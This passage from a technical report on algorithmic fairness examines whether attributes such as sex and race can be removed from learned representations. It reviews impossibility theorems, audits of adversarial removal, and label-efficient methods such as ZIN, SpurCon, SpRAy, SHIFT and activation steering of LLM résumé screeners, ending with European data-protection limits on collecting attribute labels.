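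Suppose that 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women are suited to a managerial job, and that past employers promoted all 30 suitable men but only 11 of the suitable women. A model that judges everyone's suitability correctly satisfies demographic parity, but it is wrong about 19 women when measured against the promotion records. These measured errors equal the base-rate gap, as the theorem requires, even though all 19 women are suited to the job.

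Let y* be the outcome that an unbiased process would have recorded. In each group,

P(ŷ ≠ y*) ≥ P(ŷ ≠ y) − P(y ≠ y*)

The measured error rate can therefore overstate the real one by as much as the share of wrong labels, 19 points for the women in this example. Nobody can calculate the correction from the records alone, because they do not contain y*. Bias can also hide a real difference between groups. If a disease is more common in women but doctors overlook it in them, the recorded rates may be equal, and parity will appear harmless even though it leaves ill women untreated.

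Income data raise a further difficulty because they can accurately record an unfair outcome. If an employer underpaid a woman in 1994, her low income in Adult is not a labeling error. A lender needs that figure to estimate what she can repay, but an employer who used it to set her pay would repeat the underpayment.

### Audits of incomplete removal

A small loss of accuracy may also mean that the method did not remove the attribute. Moyer and colleagues had already found this when they retrained a discriminator on Adult. Elazar and Goldberg studied the problem systematically with tweets. Their models predicted whether a tweet was positive or negative, or whether it mentioned another user. The attributes were the author's race, which an earlier project had inferred from location and wording, and the author's gender and age.

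They balanced the data so that each attribute was independent of the target and random guessing would predict the attribute with 50% accuracy. During training, the adversary's accuracy stayed near 50%, which suggested that the attribute had been completely removed. They then froze the encoder and trained a new probe.

| Target and attribute | Accuracy on target, before removal | Accuracy on target, after removal | Probe, before removal | Probe, after removal |
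|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 77.5% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 74.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The probe had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same tweets, so it was not simply a more powerful classifier. It probably succeeded because it could be trained on a fixed representation for as long as needed. The adversary had to learn from an encoder that kept changing, and that encoder only had to fool the current version of the adversary.

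Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier weights on removal and up to ten adversaries at once, but with ten the model could not learn to predict the target. When the model predicted sentiment, five adversaries lowered a probe's accuracy at predicting race to 54.8%, but no setting worked best everywhere or removed an attribute completely. Race did not correlate with sentiment in these balanced data, so removing it need not conflict with prediction. When they made the two correlate, a probe recovered race 60.6% of the time after ordinary adversarial training and 58.6% of the time with five adversaries. Accuracy on sentiment fell from 79.5% without removal to 76.8% with one adversary and 71.5% with five.

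Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, ran a much larger audit. They tested eight removal methods on six datasets, including Adult, German credit and COMPAS, at eleven strengths of removal. They used automated machine learning, software that searches for the best type of classifier and settings, instead of one fixed probe. The study took about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 automated searches.

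Methods that added randomness or rounded the representation to a few discrete values performed well, and at high strengths the automated probes approached the accuracy of guessing. With methods that did neither, including adversarial training, the probes stayed well above guessing at many or all strengths. The study did not include Unified Adversarial Invariance, which also depends on an adversary.

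Cerrato and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem. If each layer of a network always maps different inputs to different outputs, one could in principle work backwards from e to x, so e contains everything x did:

I(e;z) = I(x;z)

The theorem assumes unlimited numerical precision, no randomness, and weights and an activation function that never give two different inputs the same output. A layer with zero weight on the sex column would break the last assumption, because it would give the same output for two people who differ only in that column. Real networks can violate these assumptions, so the theorem does not always apply to them. Even when the information remains, it may be too hard for a classifier to extract, though classifiers in the experiments often could.

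Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, also had trouble removing a patient's sex from representations of chest X-rays. They scored probes by AUROC, which is the same measure as the AUC in the adversarial reweighting experiments and is 0.5 for guessing. Two adversarial methods lowered the AUROC for recovering sex only from 0.98 to about 0.95. In a smaller trial of many other methods, linear probes failed on some representations where nonlinear probes succeeded. One method lowered the sex probe's AUROC to between 0.50 and 0.51, but the AUROC for the diagnosis fell from 0.84 to about 0.75.

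Fair predictions don't show that the attribute has been removed. Cerrato and colleagues found that adversarial training gave fairly equal selection rates on COMPAS, but the attribute could still be recovered from the model's representation. They suggest that when y and z are correlated, a weak classifier can look fair because it predicts y badly. In the extreme case, a model that gives everyone the same prediction has no gap in selection rates between groups.

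### Conflicts between fairness criteria

Even complete removal guarantees only demographic parity, and other fairness criteria conflict with parity when base rates differ. In the example of 30 high-earning men and 11 high-earning women, a model that selects 20 men and 20 women can find all 11 high-earning women but at most 20 of the 30 high-earning men. The true-positive rates are then 100% for women and at most 67% for men, which violates equalized odds.

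The general conflict follows from a formula for the selection rate. If TPR and FPR are a group's true-positive and false-positive rates, then

s = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR

Equalized odds makes TPR and FPR the same in both groups, and subtracting one group's formula from the other's gives

s₁ − s₀ = (π₁ − π₀) · (TPR − FPR)

Demographic parity requires the left side to be zero. If the base rates differ, TPR must equal FPR, so the model selects high earners and low earners at the same rate and is useless for telling them apart.

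Equalized odds also conflicts with the requirement that a prediction mean the same thing in every group. Suppose an income model has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 8% for both sexes. At Adult's base rates, it predicts a high income for 23.8% of men and 13.7% of women. That prediction is correct for about 77% of those men but only 48% of those women. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) cites a proof by Alexandra Chouldechova that no imperfect classifier with yes-or-no answers can avoid this conflict when base rates differ.

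A dispute over COMPAS, recounted in *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026), made these conflicts widely known. In 2016, ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the system labeled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan then proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, only a score that predicts perfectly can be calibrated by group and also have equal error rates.

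### Impossibility theorems from 2026

Matsui Smola and Smola extended these results from predictions to representations. They assume two groups, a binary outcome and different base rates. If a representation has the same distribution in both groups, both overall and among people with the same outcome, it contains no information about the outcome. The proof uses the same subtraction as above, with distributions of e in place of selection rates.

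The paper describes this as the impossibility of fair feature learning, but the theorem rules out only representations that meet both conditions. Either condition alone is compatible with useful predictions. Matsui Smola and Smola also calculate how much usefulness a limited amount of unfairness allows. For a yes-or-no prediction, in either group,

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |π₀ − π₁|

where ε is the gap in selection rates and ρ is the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR. The income model with rates of 60% and 8% has a TPR − FPR of 0.52. On Adult, that requires a total unfairness of at least 0.52 × 0.195, or about 0.10. This model reaches the limit exactly, since its selection rates differ by 10 points and its error rates do not differ at all.

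In tests on Adult, COMPAS and Californian income data, three methods of learning fair representations mostly fell well short of this limit. Training an ordinary model and then choosing a separate, partly random threshold for each group is simpler, and it reached the limit over part of the range. But it requires knowing each person's group when making the prediction, which removing the attribute from the representation is supposed to make unnecessary.

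According to the theorem in the paper's title, no finite list of criteria can certify fairness if the groups' inputs have different distributions, because some further criterion will always fail. Here a criterion can be almost any comparison of group averages. If men and women work different hours on average, the criterion of equal average hours fails, even if nobody considers the difference unfair. The theorem therefore shows that a checklist cannot prove that two groups are statistically identical, a much stronger property than what most people mean by fairness.

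*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) studies the ratio between two groups' average losses, such as their error rates. Its first theorem assumes that even the best possible rule makes some errors in a group. A model with the same error rate for every group then cannot have an overall error rate below the lowest achievable rate in that group. For example, if the lowest possible error rate for men in the Adult dataset were 19%, equal error rates would require at least that rate for women too, although an ordinary logistic regression is wrong about only 7% of them.

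Than lists demographic parity among the criteria that its framework covers, with a cost of 1 for every person selected. But a rule that selects nobody then has no cost, so the assumption of an unavoidable cost fails and the theorem gives no limit. Another of Than's theorems, on learning from a finite sample when a perfect rule exists, shows that the expected ratio is at least 1/4 for the least favorable data. Equal error rates give a ratio of 1, which satisfies this bound, so the bound alone does not establish that one group must do worse. The paper's third source of disparity is a model too simple to describe one of the groups.

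These results don't show that removing an attribute is impossible, and they don't address whether removal needs labels. An earlier paper, *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021), proves that a designer cannot guarantee that a representation is fair without access to the distribution of the data it will be used on. For criteria such as equalized odds, the designer also needs the true outcomes. The paper notes that the distribution may change between universities or academic years, so a representation that was fair for one set of applicants may not be fair for another.

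### Marginal and class-conditional invariance

Parikh and colleagues use these conflicts to argue against removal as a goal. They distinguish marginal invariance, the usual aim of removal, from class-conditional invariance. Marginal invariance requires e to have the same distribution in every group. Class-conditional invariance requires this only among people with the same outcome, so e must have the same distribution for high-earning men and high-earning women, and likewise for low earners.

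| | Marginal invariance | Class-conditional invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | p(e\|z) = p(e) | p(e\|y,z) = p(e\|y) |
| Information about z | I(e;z) = 0 | I(e;z\|y) = 0 |
| Guarantees | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
| Conflicts with, when base rates differ | Equalized odds, calibration by group | Demographic parity, calibration by group |

The conflicts apply to predictions that are useful but imperfect. The second row shows that marginal invariance removes even the minimum information that a sufficient representation must contain, while class-conditional invariance removes only the information beyond that minimum.

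Parikh and colleagues also object to marginal invariance because it can require treating similar people differently. If a disease is more common in men, the encoder can give men and women the same distribution of e only by representing some men and women with similar symptoms differently. A model may then assign different risks to two such patients because of their sex, which many people hope removal will prevent.

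Class-conditional invariance has a related weakness. Suppose women with a disease tend to have more severe cases than men with it. The method must give ill women and ill men the same distribution of e, so either e loses information about severity or the same value of e indicates a different severity in each sex.

The two conditions also react differently when base rates change. The distribution of e in a group is a mixture of its distributions for positive and negative outcomes, weighted by the base rate:

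p(e|z) = π_z · p(e|y=1,z) + (1 − π_z) · p(e|y=0,z)

If only the base rates change, the distributions within each outcome stay the same, so class-conditional invariance still holds. Each group's overall distribution mixes these in different proportions, so marginal invariance can fail. Parikh and colleagues trained models on groups with equal base rates and tested them on data with increasingly unequal ones. Under marginal invariance, the difference in selection rates grew from 0.02 to 0.19. Under class-conditional invariance, the equalized-odds gap, which measures how much the groups' true-positive and false-positive rates differ, stayed between 0.03 and 0.05.

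### The experiments on tables and chest X-rays

Parikh and colleagues ran their main experiments on five tables of records and two X-ray tasks. The tables were the Adult dataset, a Dutch census, American data on crime by community, Taiwanese credit records and COMPAS. The X-ray tasks were diagnosing fluid in the lungs (edema) and an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). They trained 1,800 models on the tables, varying the base rates, the strength of removal, the columns and the random starting point, and another 60 on the X-rays.

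They chose a fair normalizing flow, which passes each group's data through a reversible network and trains the networks to give the groups' outputs the same distribution. They used up to five types of probe on the tables and reported the best score. None of the methods achieved exact invariance. At the strongest setting, the best probe's AUROC for the attribute fell to between 0.52 and 0.58 on the tables under marginal removal, but was still above 0.6 on the X-rays.

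The next table gives the results after the researchers widened the base-rate gap by removing half the positive examples from the group with the lower rate. On Adult, this lowered the share of women with a high income from 11% to 6% and left the men's share at about 31%. AUROC measures how well a model ranks people by the target.

| Data | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, marginal | AUROC, class-conditional | Odds gap, ordinary | Odds gap, marginal | Odds gap, class-conditional |
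|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Edema | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

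Marginal removal on Adult cut the difference in selection rates between men and women from 0.40 to 0.04, but it also lowered AUROC by 10 points and raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.28 to 0.40. Class-conditional removal lowered AUROC by 3 points and reduced the odds gap to 0.08, but the difference in selection rates was still 0.17. Both methods made calibration much worse.

The odds gaps depend on the threshold above which a model predicts a high income. Parikh and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. At the more common threshold of 0.5, the odds gap on Adult is 0.06 after marginal removal, compared with 0.39 for the ordinary model, but this is hardly a success because the model then predicts very few high incomes. Its accuracy is 78%, and predicting a low income for everyone would score about 77%.

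The class-conditional results on the tabular datasets are less certain. An appendix table of individual runs, supposedly for the same setting, lists equalized-odds gaps of 0.41 to 0.48 on Adult, compared with the 0.08 in the main results. On the Dutch census, it lists gaps of 0.06 to 0.07, slightly worse than ordinary training. These runs may have used different settings, since their probe scores also differ, and another appendix table matches the main results. In both sets of results, the class-conditional method ranks people much better than marginal removal does, but its advantage on equalized odds needs confirmation.

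Marginal removal worked better on the X-rays than one would expect from the paper's argument. Strong marginal removal halved the odds gap and lowered AUROC by one point. A medium setting did better, reducing the gap from 0.10 to 0.02 for edema and from 0.09 to 0.01 for cardiomegaly, with almost no loss of AUROC. These gaps are about as small as with the strongest class-conditional models. The base-rate gaps were smaller here, at most 10 points in the test images, and the ordinary models had encoded sex far more strongly than the diagnosis required.

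### Reducing the excess

Parikh and colleagues conclude that developers should reduce information about the attribute to the minimum needed for accurate, robust and fair prediction, but not try to eliminate it. All of their ordinary models encoded more than this minimum. They suspect that earlier studies found benefits from removal because their methods had not removed all of this information. The medium setting on the X-rays fits this explanation.

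They recommend avoiding marginal invariance unless base rates are nearly equal, and see no reason to prefer it to the class-conditional version. Even a developer who wants demographic parity may not need an invariant representation, because parity concerns predictions. On the Dutch census, Parikh and colleagues aligned only the final scores of men and women. This reduced the difference in selection rates to 0.006, about the same as with marginal removal, while AUROC was 0.81 compared with 0.71 for marginal removal. Much of the loss in AUROC from marginal removal therefore came from erasing the attribute throughout the representation rather than from parity itself.

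The best remaining reason to change the representation is to share it with others. Cerrato and colleagues imagine a trusted regulator who has the attribute labels, removes the attribute and passes the result to companies that will train their own models. The regulator cannot control those models' scores or thresholds, so the protection has to be in the data. This works only if no probe a company might use can recover the attribute, and removal rarely met that standard in the audits.

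### The case for demographic parity

Supporters of demographic parity can reply that Parikh and colleagues rely on the recorded outcomes. AUROC, equalized odds and class-conditional invariance all compare predictions with y. In the promotion example, a model that exactly reproduces the records satisfies equalized odds, because it selects everyone the employers promoted and nobody else. It also repeats all 19 unjustified refusals. Demographic parity does not use y to judge fairness, so biased records cannot make a large difference in selection rates look acceptable.

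This reply is strongest where the outcome was somebody's decision, as in hiring. Matsui Smola and Smola likewise suggest that equal selection rates may matter most in hiring and equal error rates in criminal justice. The reply is much weaker for a disease that really is more common in one sex, where equal rates of diagnosis would mean missing patients in one group or diagnosing healthy people in the other.

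Parity also controls only how many people a model selects, so a firm could meet it by promoting 19 more women at random. The biased records used to train the model contain little information about which women the employers wrongly refused. If the firm can identify suitable candidates in another way, such as a work test, it can correct the labels. Without such evidence, the choice between parity and equalized odds depends on how much of the gap in the records one believes is unjust.

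Both kinds of removal need attribute labels. The class-conditional kind also divides each sex by outcome, so it needs enough labeled examples in every combination. On Communities and Crime, where one such combination had fewer than 80 examples, it raised the equalized-odds gap instead of lowering it. Fair normalizing flows need even more labels, because the original method also requires the attribute of each new person, as Cerrato and colleagues note.

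## How much annotation is enough

Removal methods such as Unified Adversarial Invariance use a label for the attribute of every person in the training data. The argument for labels shows only that inputs and targets do not identify what to remove, so the missing information has to come from elsewhere. It might be enough to label one person in a thousand, to record something other than the attribute, or to have somebody judge what a trained model has learned.

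### Auxiliary variables

Lin and colleagues proved that x and y alone cannot identify the spurious features. Their method, ZIN, therefore also uses an auxiliary variable a for each training example, such as the time or place of a photograph. Cameras often record these, so nobody has to label them by hand.

ZIN learns a rule k(a) that sorts the examples into environments, and also a representation that works equally well in all of them. It minimizes

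average loss + λ · Σₖ [loss of the shared predictor in k − loss of k's own predictor in k]

The shared predictor computes y from e in every environment, and each environment also has its own predictor. Suppose e includes a feature that matches y 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in another. Each environment's own predictor can give the feature the right weight, so it does better than the shared one and the bracket is positive. Training therefore pushes the feature out of e. The sorting rule has the opposite objective, which is to make the penalty as large as possible, because a split that exposes no differences is useless.

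The auxiliary variable must meet two conditions. Let x_v be the features to keep and x_s be any one of the features to discard.

- H(y|x_v, k(a)) = H(y|x_v) for every rule k. Anyone who knows x_v learns nothing more about y from a.
- H(y|x_s, k(a)) < H(y|x_s) for at least one rule k. Some split must change the relationship between the spurious feature and y.

Lin and colleagues proved that, under some further assumptions, these conditions are enough for ZIN to find the right features. They also proved that both conditions are necessary. If the first fails, ZIN drops a feature it should keep, and if the second fails, it keeps a spurious one.

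They checked the second condition with artificial data in which every example had two map coordinates and the spurious correlation changed along only one of them. ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment was 77.2% when it received that coordinate and 16.8%, about the same as for ordinary training, when it received the other. A task with satellite data illustrates the first condition. Models trained to recognize types of land cover outside Africa were tested in Africa, where ordinary training was 58.3% accurate. Latitude and longitude raised this to 66.1%, but climate records raised it only to 62.5%. Lin and colleagues explain that climate itself helps to predict land cover, which breaks the condition.

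The experiment closest to a fairness problem used CelebA. The task was to recognize smiles, and smiling was correlated with gender in the training data. ZIN did not receive the gender labels. Its auxiliary variables came from seven other attributes recorded for every picture: young, blond hair, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, big nose, bags under the eyes and chubby.

| Method | Supplied for each training picture | Mean test accuracy | Worst test accuracy |
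|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| EIIL | Nothing | 71.5% | 50.5% |
| ZIN | One other attribute | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| ZIN | Four other attributes | 75.2% | 63.5% |
| ZIN | Seven other attributes | 76.3% | 67.3% |
| Group DRO | Gender | 74.3% | 58.1% |
| IRM | Gender | 78.4% | 75.0% |

With seven attributes, ZIN recovered most of the benefit that IRM got from knowing gender. But this saves no labor, because seven labels per picture helped less than one gender label. The result is useful mainly where the other labels already exist or where recording gender is not allowed. At least one of the seven attributes, "high cheekbones", also looks like a poor choice. A smile raises the cheeks, so this attribute probably depends on the target, which would violate the first condition. Choosing suitable variables therefore requires some knowledge of what causes what.

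### A few labeled examples

A developer who can record the attribute for some people may not need it for everyone. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP*, trained the discriminator only on examples with an attribute label and the predictor on all examples. Their first task was to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad. The attribute was whether the tweet's language resembled African-American English (AAE) or Standard American English (SAE), and 80% of the 100,000 training tweets were either happy and in AAE or sad and in SAE.

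Using 10,000 attribute labels gave almost the same results as using all 100,000. With 1,000 labels, the method still narrowed the gap in true-positive rates between the two groups, but it lost more accuracy. In a second task, hate speech detection, the attribute was whether a tweet's author was older or younger than the median age. Labels for 0.1% of about 31,000 training tweets, or roughly 31 authors, worked nearly as well as labels for all of them.

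However, Han and colleagues needed more than the 31 labels, because they chose the strength of removal by measuring the gap on a validation set of several thousand tweets that also needed attribute labels. The audits of removal methods also found that a small gap doesn't show that the attribute is gone.

A few labels can also serve to estimate the rest. Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *SpurCon*, did this mainly for medical images, in which a tube or a ruler can give away the diagnosis:

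- An expert labels ten images for each combination of diagnosis and attribute, or 40 in all if both have two values.
- A pretrained encoder turns every image into a representation.
- The average representation of the 20 labeled images with a given attribute value becomes the prototype for that value.
- Every other image takes the attribute value of the most similar prototype.

These estimates had an AUC of 0.954 for the backgrounds in Waterbirds, 0.973 for medical devices in chest X-rays and 0.809 for rulers in photographs of skin lesions. Nadir and colleagues then trained a small network to give similar representations to images with the same diagnosis. The training put the most weight on pairs of images from the same patient that differed in the estimated attribute. The next table compares the network's worst-group accuracy with that of a logistic regression on the original representations.

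| Method | Waterbirds | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 58.1% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| The same, with rare estimated groups weighted up | 79.4% | 71.0% | 58.6% |
| SpurCon | 87.1% | 73.0% | 65.0% |

Most of the improvement on the medical images came from the estimated labels, since a plain logistic regression that used them did nearly as well as the full method.

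The estimated labels are least accurate for the group where accuracy matters most, scans that show a collapsed lung and no medical device. The X-ray data used for training and validation contain 690 such scans, but the prototypes assigned only 307 scans to this group, so they mislabeled at least 383 of the 690 despite the AUC of 0.973. Labeling errors can lower worst-group accuracy, which fell from 65.0% to 54.7% on the skin photographs when a further 20% of the estimated labels were corrupted.

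Collecting forty labels may also require looking at many more than forty images, because someone has to find examples of the rare combinations. Only 221 of the 17,492 scans with no abnormal finding showed a device, so a person looking through them at random would need to view about 800 to find ten. Similar prototypes may also work less well for race or age, which are not visible objects like tubes, rulers and backgrounds.

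### Groups from a model's explanations

A developer with a few labels still has to know which attribute to label. Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, is meant to reveal that attribute. It computes a heat map for each image, showing the areas the model's prediction depended on, and then groups images with similar maps. If a model recognizes some images by their content and others by a watermark, the two groups should form separate clusters. Someone who inspects the clusters can then label hundreds of images at once.

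Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, measured the accuracy of such labels. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images, with as few as ten in the smallest groups. On artificial pictures of squares, where the shortcut was background brightness, the labels were nearly perfect. On photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces, where the shortcut was the opacity of a watermark, SpRAy's labels put 30 unsmiling faces in the opaque-watermark group, but only six belonged there.

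Delzer and Bender obtained no usable labels when the task was to recognize blond hair and the shortcut was gender, because the clusters often followed the background color instead. They suspect that gender is too complex, since it shows in many small features such as beards, makeup and the shape of the chin. This is a bad sign for fairness, where the attributes are usually just as complex.

Even the successful labels depended on a person. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender tried many settings, plotted the results and outlined the clusters by hand. They knew which shortcut to look for, and doubt that someone who didn't could have found the same clusters.

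Labels of this quality help less than true ones. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, an uncorrected model averaged 72.5% accuracy across the four groups. Retraining its last layer on equal numbers from each group raised this to 82.7% with true labels and 76.1% with SpRAy's. A method that penalizes sensitivity to the shortcut reached 79.8% with true labels but only 68.8% with SpRAy's, which is worse than no correction. In some comparisons SpRAy's labels helped more than true ones, probably because most of the validation sets had only two images from each of the smallest groups.

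The best method in the study, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, needs no group labels. A generator alters each image just enough to change the model's prediction, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed too. If it has not, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. In one version of the hair task, this raised worst-group accuracy from 40.6% to 67.9%. But the method needs a different kind of annotation. The teacher must make four judgements per image, or about 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000. In the experiments, the teacher was a second model trained on balanced data, not a human expert.

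### Labels borrowed from another dataset

Han and colleagues also tried training the discriminator on people who were not in the main dataset. They hoped that an encoder trained to hide the attribute for these people would also hide it for people in the main dataset.

For the happy and sad tweets, the race labels came from the hate-speech data. The definitions did not quite match, since one dataset classifies authors as "white" or "other" and the second divides tweets by dialect. Some of the resulting models halved the gap in true-positive rates with almost no loss of accuracy. Overall, a whole dataset of borrowed labels worked better than randomly changing predictions, but worse than a thousand labels for the original tweets, which covered 1% of them.

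In another test, the main task was to identify parts of speech, and the borrowed labels were the ages of people who had written online reviews. The original model's accuracy differed by 1.74 percentage points between older and younger writers. Borrowed labels reduced the difference to 1.57 points at best, and so small a change on a test set of only 600 sentences is hardly evidence of an effect. Han and colleagues chose which reviews to borrow by how well a classifier could predict the writer's age from the main model's representation. Choosing reviews at random brought almost no improvement.

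### Judging features instead of examples

In the hardest case, even a complete set of attribute labels is useless. Suppose all the professors in the training data are men and all the nurses are women. The gender labels then duplicate the profession labels, and there are no male nurses to give extra weight to. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) used this case to test SHIFT, a method in which a person judges what the model has learned instead of labeling examples.

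The data were short professional biographies, and the classifier used the internal representations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. SHIFT relies on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal numbers as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They learn these features from text without any labels. The method has four steps:

- Find the features that contribute most to the classifier's predictions. There were 67.
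- Have a person read the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and the words whose probability it changes, and decide whether it is relevant to the task. The person judged 55 to be irrelevant, such as features that promote words associated with women.
- Set the irrelevant features to zero.
- If necessary, train the classifier further on the same biographies.

The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column in the table shows how often the classifier's answers matched a person's gender instead of their profession, so 50% means the answers were unrelated to gender.

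| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Match with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With 67 judgements and no labels for gender, SHIFT performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. The result after further training is the most convincing. Gender still predicted profession perfectly in that training data, so the classifier would probably have gone back to using gender if much information about it had remained easy to use.

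SHIFT needs a sparse autoencoder for the model, which takes a lot of compute to train, and a person can't judge anything the autoencoder fails to capture. The person also has to be able to interpret the features. When the researchers tried the method on individual neurons, hardly any were interpretable, and they gave up. The test is also easy in some respects, because a biography contains plenty of evidence of profession that is unrelated to gender. A feature for part-time work in an income model would be harder to judge.

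In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) replaced the human annotator with a language model. After they adjusted its instructions using 60 hand-labeled features, its agreement with the human labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It tended to miss features related to a concept. Their alternative was to select features with a probe for the unwanted attribute, which requires labels for that attribute. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also needed labels, because it chose features by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced data. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) applied a simplified version of SHIFT to a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, but its researchers still picked the gender features by hand.

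### Directions from name-swapped prompts

With language models, a developer can write examples whose attributes are already known. Two job applications that differ only in whether the applicant is called "he" or "she" are already labeled by gender, and no real applicant has to reveal theirs. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used prompts of this kind to find representations of race and gender in language models that screen résumés. The prompts came from an earlier set of 116 invented scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, that signal race and gender through names, pronouns or explicit statements.

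Let m₁ and m₀ be the average representations of the prompts for two groups at one layer of the model, and σ the spread of each entry. The method computes a direction u and a midpoint b:

u = (m₁ − m₀) / σ, rescaled to length 1

b = ½ · (⟨m₁,u⟩ + ⟨m₀,u⟩)

Here ⟨e,u⟩ measures how far a representation e extends in the direction u. While the model reads a real résumé, the method changes each representation to

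e′ = e − (⟨e,u⟩ − b) · u

so that every applicant has the same value, b, in that direction. It repeats this at every layer, for race and for gender.

The models treated groups almost equally in simple tests. But when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The differences favored Black over white candidates and women over men, even though the prompts told the models not to discriminate. In the open models, whose representations they could edit, the method always reduced the gap to below 2.5 points, and usually to below one. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two of the model families and by 1 to 3.7 points for a third.

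The directions also worked for a cue that was not used to find them. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the résumés and added membership in an alumni group at either a historically Black college or a mostly white one. This brought back racial bias, and the same race directions greatly reduced it. An earlier attempt by other researchers to erase racial bias from language models only halved it and worked poorly when the prompt was reworded.

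The small loss in performance does not carry over to the income data. Karvonen and Marks paired the same résumés with names from each group, so race and gender were independent of the applicants' qualifications. In this report's terms, they turned a biasing attribute into a nuisance factor. Also, a nonlinear probe may still recover the attribute after representations are made equal in one direction.

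Three papers from 2026 point to further limits. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* found the same preference for women and Black candidates, along with a penalty for disabled candidates. Prompts that vary only race and gender would not reveal that penalty, so someone has to think to vary disability too. *Small Changes, Big Impact* found demographic bias when 18 models screened anonymized résumés that contained only subtle social and cultural markers. Equal hiring rates may not rule out bias either. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups, but the internal signals that influence hiring did.

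### Inputs and targets alone

None of these methods can work reliably from x and y alone. Lin and colleagues proved this for ZIN. If the sorting rule may use y, it can put everyone with a high income in one environment and everyone else in the other. The environment then determines the target, so even legitimate features seem to have an unstable relationship with y, and the first condition fails. The same proof covers EIIL, whose environments also depend on y.

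Lin and colleagues also tried this on the artificial data with map coordinates. Using x and y in place of the auxiliary variable gave a worst-case accuracy of 58.9%, compared with 77.2% for the right coordinate and 16.6% for ordinary training. The gain over ordinary training was measured on data in which the spurious feature was the stronger predictor. This condition also favors EIIL, and x and y alone are not enough to tell whether it holds.

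The other methods fail this test more simply. Someone had to recognize SpRAy's clusters. SHIFT's features came from unlabeled text, but gender and profession predicted the target equally well, so only a reader who knew what the task was meant to measure could tell which features to delete. A language model making this judgement relies on what it has learned about gender from other text. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reverses the label-free approach, erasing gender or race using the attribute labels but not the target.

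Removing a biasing attribute therefore does not always require a label for every training example. For some tasks, a few dozen labels, 67 judgements or a set of invented applicants achieved most of the correction. Checking the results took more labels. The biographies in SHIFT's test set all had gender labels, and Nadir and colleagues needed the true attribute of each test image to calculate worst-group accuracy. Only 27 of the 6,345 images in their test set of skin photographs show a malignant lesion next to a ruler, so one mistake in that group changes its accuracy by almost four percentage points.

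## Whether attribute labels can be collected, and how accurate they are

Even a method that needs only forty attribute labels depends on someone to supply them. Researchers who use the Adult dataset already have labels for race, sex and age from the census. A bank or an employer has to ask its applicants for this information, and the law often restricts such questions, especially about race. An organization can estimate missing labels, but errors in the estimates can hide a disparity or exaggerate it.

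### The European rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data. According to the annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, these cover a person's race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. Age and gender are not on the list, so a company needs only the lawful reason required to record any personal data. Age and gender, the two attributes in the fairness experiments by Jaiswal and colleagues, are therefore easier to label in Europe than race.

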